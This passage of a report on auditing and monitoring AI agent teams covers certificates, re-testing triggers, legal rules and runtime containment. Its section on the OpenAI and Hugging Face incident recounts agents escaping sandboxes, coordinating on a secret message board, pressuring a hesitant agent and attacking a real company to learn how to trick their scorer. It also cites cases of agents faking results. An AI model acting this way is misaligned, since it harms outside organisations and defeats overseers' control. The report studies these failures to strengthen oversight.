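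Sampling forty seconds of messages would cut the sampling error to 3.3 points, but the loss could grow by 9 points in the meantime, so the alarm level would fall to 7.7%. The monitor would still ground about 15% of flights unnecessarily. It would be better for the drones to send four times as many short "still here" signals. With 400 messages in ten seconds, the alarm level is 13.7%, and a normal loss of 5% practically never reaches it. But the extra signals could overload the radio, so the testers have to repeat the loss test with them. The testers should also replay losses recorded in real tunnels, because radio losses tend to come in bursts, which makes the estimate less reliable than the formula predicts.

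The response to the alarm needs testing too. A failing radio may not deliver an order to land, so each drone has to stop by itself. A drone that lands inside the corridor will block it, so any drone already inside should leave before landing. If the radio goes completely silent, the drone has no numbered messages to compare, so it also needs a timer. The testers can check all this by switching on the monitor and blocking 25% of the messages, then all of them.

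Other test results lead to limits in the same way:

| Test result | Limit | Alarm in service | Reason to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlocks rise above 20% message loss | 20% loss | 13.7% loss | A deadlock below the limit |
| The corridor is full at 120 crossings an hour | 100 crossings an hour | More than two drones waiting | A longer or busier tunnel |
| Nobody has tested more than four drones | Four drones | A fifth drone connects | A larger team |
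| Agents copy cheats from the shared record | Only independently checked code enters the record | A later check finds a cheat | Any cheat that got through |

The service log records how often each stress occurs, which the test bench can't measure. If the loss reaches 25% in 1 flight out of 500, and 6.2% of such flights end in deadlock, the drones will deadlock about once in 8,000 flights without a monitor. A monitor that stops 95% of the high-loss flights in time would reduce this to about once in 160,000, assuming it is no more likely to miss the flights that would deadlock than the other high-loss flights. Sudden bursts of loss could easily make that assumption false.

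If people have to respond to the alarms, testers also need to measure those people's limits. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slipping known-bad outputs into the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. When a reviewer's workload exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

### An envelope and a certificate for one agent version

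Tuan and Sanyal propose a standard five-part form for an agent's operating envelope. Their example is the compliance agent mentioned earlier, and the drone column is an invented parallel example.

| Part | Compliance agent | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Flag suspicious transactions, file reports, escalate | Photograph walls, enter the corridor while holding the token |
| Domain | Money laundering, identity checks, sanctions | Crack inspection in tunnels with the tested layout |
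| Safety properties | Never tell customers that a report about them exists | Never enter an occupied corridor |
| Regulations | US rules against money laundering | Local rules for drone flights |
| Autonomy | Act alone within limits, escalate when unsure | The same |

There are four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person approves every action. At the second, a person approves the agent's plan. At the third, the agent acts alone but escalates when unsure. At the highest, it acts alone and reports afterwards. Each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass rate.

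A run complies with the envelope only if every step stays within the permissions and the domain and breaks none of the safety properties or regulations. The same check works on test-bench and live traces, so testers and operators can use one definition of a violation. But none of the five parts is meant for physical conditions or other agents, so the drone operator would have to add the limits on message loss and team size.

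An agent that passes receives a certificate containing the envelope, the test scenarios, the results, the verdict, the date and a digital signature. The signature ties the certificate to specific versions of the agent's code, its model and the ontology (a structured description of the industry's terms and rules). Changing any of these invalidates the certificate, which also expires after a set time and can't be transferred to another agent.

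The verdict depends on the share of scenarios the agent passes:

| Pass rate | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Approved | The software allows deployment |
| 80% to just under 95% | Conditional | An authorised person has to review the agent first |
| Under 80% | Rejected | The software blocks deployment |

Tuan and Sanyal call these cut-offs illustrative and have not compared them with real incident rates. No agent in their pilot reached 95%. A single pass rate is also a poor basis for approving agents for safety-critical work, because a drone that crashed in 40 of 1,000 scenarios and passed the rest would be approved. An operator should add a rule that any violation of a safety property blocks approval.

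The pilot compared ways of writing scenarios and did not test whether certificates prevent failures. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 1,800 scenarios for companies in the United States and Vietnam, using four kinds of source material. The researchers then compared how many of the 125 legal requirements the scenarios from each kind of material covered.

| Material | Requirements covered | Corrected *p*-value against the ontology |
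|---|---|---|
| Ontology | 48.3% | – |
| Excerpts from the ontology as plain text | 45% | 1.0 |
| Only the agent's role and industry | 41% | 0.243 |
| Invented customer types | 33.1% | 0.0006 |

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons, here three, because making more comparisons raises the odds of finding a difference by chance. After the correction, only the ontology's lead over invented customer types remained statistically significant. Plain text from the same source did about as well as the ontology, so the pilot doesn't show that a company needs a structured ontology.

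The scenarios that covered more of the law didn't find more faults either. The researchers planted 25 faults in the agents. When run, scenarios based on the ontology exposed 40% of them and scenarios based on plain text exposed 57%, though the study found no statistically reliable differences in fault detection. An auditor who relies on coverage alone could choose the less effective test set.

The framework requires 95% coverage for a certificate, about twice what the best method achieved. In the main pilot, Claude both wrote and judged the scenarios. One author, Tuan, wrote both the ontology and the list of requirements, and he founded the company that develops the platform. Two other models also covered more requirements with the ontology than with customer types, but Claude judged their scenarios too.

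For teams of agents, Tuan and Sanyal offer only ideas for future work. One is to intersect the agents' envelopes, allowing only what every agent may do. This could easily be too strict. If only the coder may edit files and only the reviewer may merge them, the intersection allows neither action. It can also be too loose because it can let drones A and B enter the corridor at the same moment, as separate permission lists can.

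Auditors could also combine probabilities. If each of four agents keeps its guarantees in at least 99.9% of runs, all four do so in at least 99.6% of runs, even if their failures are related. But this helps only if the four guarantees together make the team safe, which an audit of the whole team has to establish. For now, issuing one certificate for the team makes more sense than issuing one for each member.

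### Changes that make an audit out of date

A certificate tied to code, model and ontology covers some important changes, but a team of agents can also change through its memory, partners or size.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may choose differently in the same situation | All past failures, plus a search for failures that only the new version has |
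| New tool or permission | The agents can do things that no test covered | Misuse of the tool, and its failure |
| New memory | An agent's history affects its choices | Copies of memories from service, including the longest |
| New partner | The partner may follow different conventions | Runs with the new partner |
| Different team size | Queues and conflicts change | Runs below, at and above the new size |

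The dining philosophers experiment illustrates the last row well, since a tester with results for only five agents would have badly mispredicted the results for ten.

Changes to the agents' memory are the hardest to handle because they may happen after every task, and nobody can repeat the audit that often. An operator can restore the tested memory before each task, but the agents then lose whatever they have learned since the audit. Otherwise, the audit has to cover a range of memories, and the envelope should limit how long the agents may keep adding to their memory.

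A supplier may also update a model without telling its customers. The operator can ask for a fixed version and rerun a small set of test scenarios every day. The scenarios should be hard, because a test that the team always passes reveals little about small changes. If the team normally deadlocks in 10% of runs of a hard scenario, 50 runs would produce ten or more deadlocks only about 2.5% of the time. If an update tripled the deadlock rate to 30%, that would happen about 96% of the time.

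Incidents elsewhere can also be a reason to test again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Their findings would help an operator decide which tests to repeat, because a fault in a model affects every team that uses it, while a badly configured tool may affect only one.

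Some reviews are also scheduled. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Both scheduled and event-driven reviews are necessary, because gradual changes may never trigger an alarm and six months is far too long to wait after a sudden change.

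### Agents run by other organisations

Suppose a second company sends its own drones into the tunnel. The first company can't inspect their policies, doesn't control their updates and may not be able to borrow the drones for tests. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much governance the agents share.

| Situation | What an organisation can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
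| One organisation runs all the agents | The complete system, in a copy of its real setting | Whether the copy is realistic |
| Several organisations share rules and infrastructure | The complete system, if they agree to test together | Changes that a partner makes afterwards |
| Agents meet strangers in an open environment | Its own agents against simulated and hostile partners | How the strangers will behave |

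An organisation can easily misjudge which situation it is in. A company may think its customer-service system involves only its own agents, but if a customer uses an AI agent to request a refund, the system is also dealing with an agent the company doesn't control. An audit that simulated only human customers would miss this.

For the middle case, Reid and colleagues recommend that the shared rules make joint testing mandatory and that the organisations build a shared sandbox, an isolated environment where each can test how its agents behave with the other organisations' agents. If this isn't possible, an organisation can build simulated partners, but this gives weaker evidence because the results depend on its guesses about the real ones. For the tunnel, the testers could build drones that are overcautious, never give way, stop responding, or send false messages. A team that copes with all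 four has passed a useful test, but the real drones may combine these behaviours or do something else.

Some failures between organisations are easy to stage. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during negotiations that last several days, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. A tester can lower the limit halfway through a simulated negotiation and see whether the agent still agrees to a price above it. The tester can also cause a failure in a joint test and ask both organisations to reconstruct it from their logs, to see whether the two sets of records fit together.

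Because joint tests can't cover every future partner, more of the protection has to happen at runtime. Reid and colleagues suggest shared monitoring of the whole population of agents, circuit breakers that pause or slow activity, and waiting periods before transactions become final. A waiting period protects the buyer even if nobody knows how the seller's agent works, but it doesn't help with drone collisions. In the tunnel, the two companies could instead require all drones to use one electronic token for the corridor and refuse entry to any drone that doesn't support it.

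In open environments, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown partner as potentially hostile. Limiting what the organisation's own agents can do is often the most practical option, because testers can check those limits without knowing who the partners will be.

### Testing and monitoring in law

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires both pre-deployment testing and later monitoring for high-risk AI systems. Article 9 requires providers to test a system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, before they sell it or put it into service. Article 72 requires them to keep collecting and analysing data on its performance afterwards, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Providers must then use these data in their risk management to look for new risks. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which establishes whether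 the system meets the Act's requirements.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties and August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. Tuan and Sanyal report that it classifies AI in banking and insurance as high-risk and gives those industries until September 2027 to comply.

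EU rules on algorithmic trading are older and more specific. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before using it or substantially updating it. It must also check that its system works correctly with the trading venue's system. When it first deploys the algorithm, it must set limits, including on the number of orders and the size of its positions.

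Every year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. During trading, monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders.

These rules are the closest legal precedent for the approach described here, because they connect prior tests, operating limits, alarms and a way to stop. The kill function doesn't transfer directly to robots, because cancelling an unfilled order is usually safe, but cutting power to a flying drone makes it fall. The drone needs a tested way to stop, such as hovering or landing outside the corridor.

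### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An audit can cause harm if the agents escape the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents worked on separate tasks in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how stuck agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. This improvised message board let them share discoveries and divide up work, although nobody had allowed them to communicate. Agents then got onto the internet through security flaws and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed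 on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and the research organisation Redwood Research. From July 7 to 13, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, agents had found a general way to cheat on the test, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject it. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

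The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated because its task didn't authorise an attack on a real company, then continued after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. Testing one agent alone could have revealed the cheating, but not how agents would respond to messages like this.

OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests either. But the network security alarms were on, and they went off before the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

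| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | An alarm leads staff to the message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Another alarm reveals that agents have taken control of the shared service, and staff take it offline |
| July 7 | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
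| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A further alarm starts the investigation that uncovers the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On June 27, staff had enough information to connect the alarm to the test, but no rule required them to stop the test. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alarm was genuine, so applying this rule to it would have led to a pause two weeks before the attack.

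OpenAI also says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with hindsight. The evidence also comes only from OpenAI's own tests, because the outside investigation didn't cover safeguards.

### Runtime protection for the test bench

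Testers sometimes have good reason to switch safeguards off. For example, a filter that blocks hacking requests would prevent them from measuring how well a model can hack. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its normal customer software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. These protections are useful after deployment, but testing only with them in place would hide what the model can do without them.

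Safeguards that only watch, contain or stop a run don't have this drawback and can stay on. Testers might disable the drones' collision avoidance to see how the policies perform without it, but they would still fly the drones inside a net with an operator ready to stop the flight. For software agents, the equivalents are a sandbox, a monitor on its network connections, and a switch outside the agents' control that stops the whole run.

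Containment also protects the results. If agents pass answers to each other, their test runs are no longer independent, and a thousand clean runs could all depend on one shared trick. If the protection has to stop a run, the testers should count it as a failure instead of leaving it out. Suppose it stops 10 of 1,000 flights just before a collision and the other 990 are clean. Leaving out the 10 would give a failure rate of zero instead of 1%.

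Tests should give credit to an agent that correctly reports that it can't finish an impossible task. OpenAI is expanding training that similarly rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Rewarding these responses removes one reason for agents to look for forbidden routes, but the sandbox must still contain agents that look for them anyway.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all tests where its strongest models use tools. By November 2026, it was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that monitoring adds 20% to computing costs during development. That is substantial, but a developer can reduce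 it by using the most expensive monitoring only where agents have powerful tools or a possible route out of the sandbox.

eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed tests in which models reached real organisations. Anderson describes UK AI Security Institute tests in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were meant to be separate. Anderson recommends that the monitor be a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family, because whatever causes one copy of a model to misbehave may affect the others too.

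Auditors should test the test bench before running agents on it. Reid and colleagues recommend containment testing, in which people take the place of the agent's model and try to get past the agent's restrictions. They could leave a message where another run might find it, try to contact a harmless outside server, and start a second agent that keeps working after the first one stops. Each attempt should fail or raise an alarm, and the stop switch should shut down every agent, including any that other agents have started.
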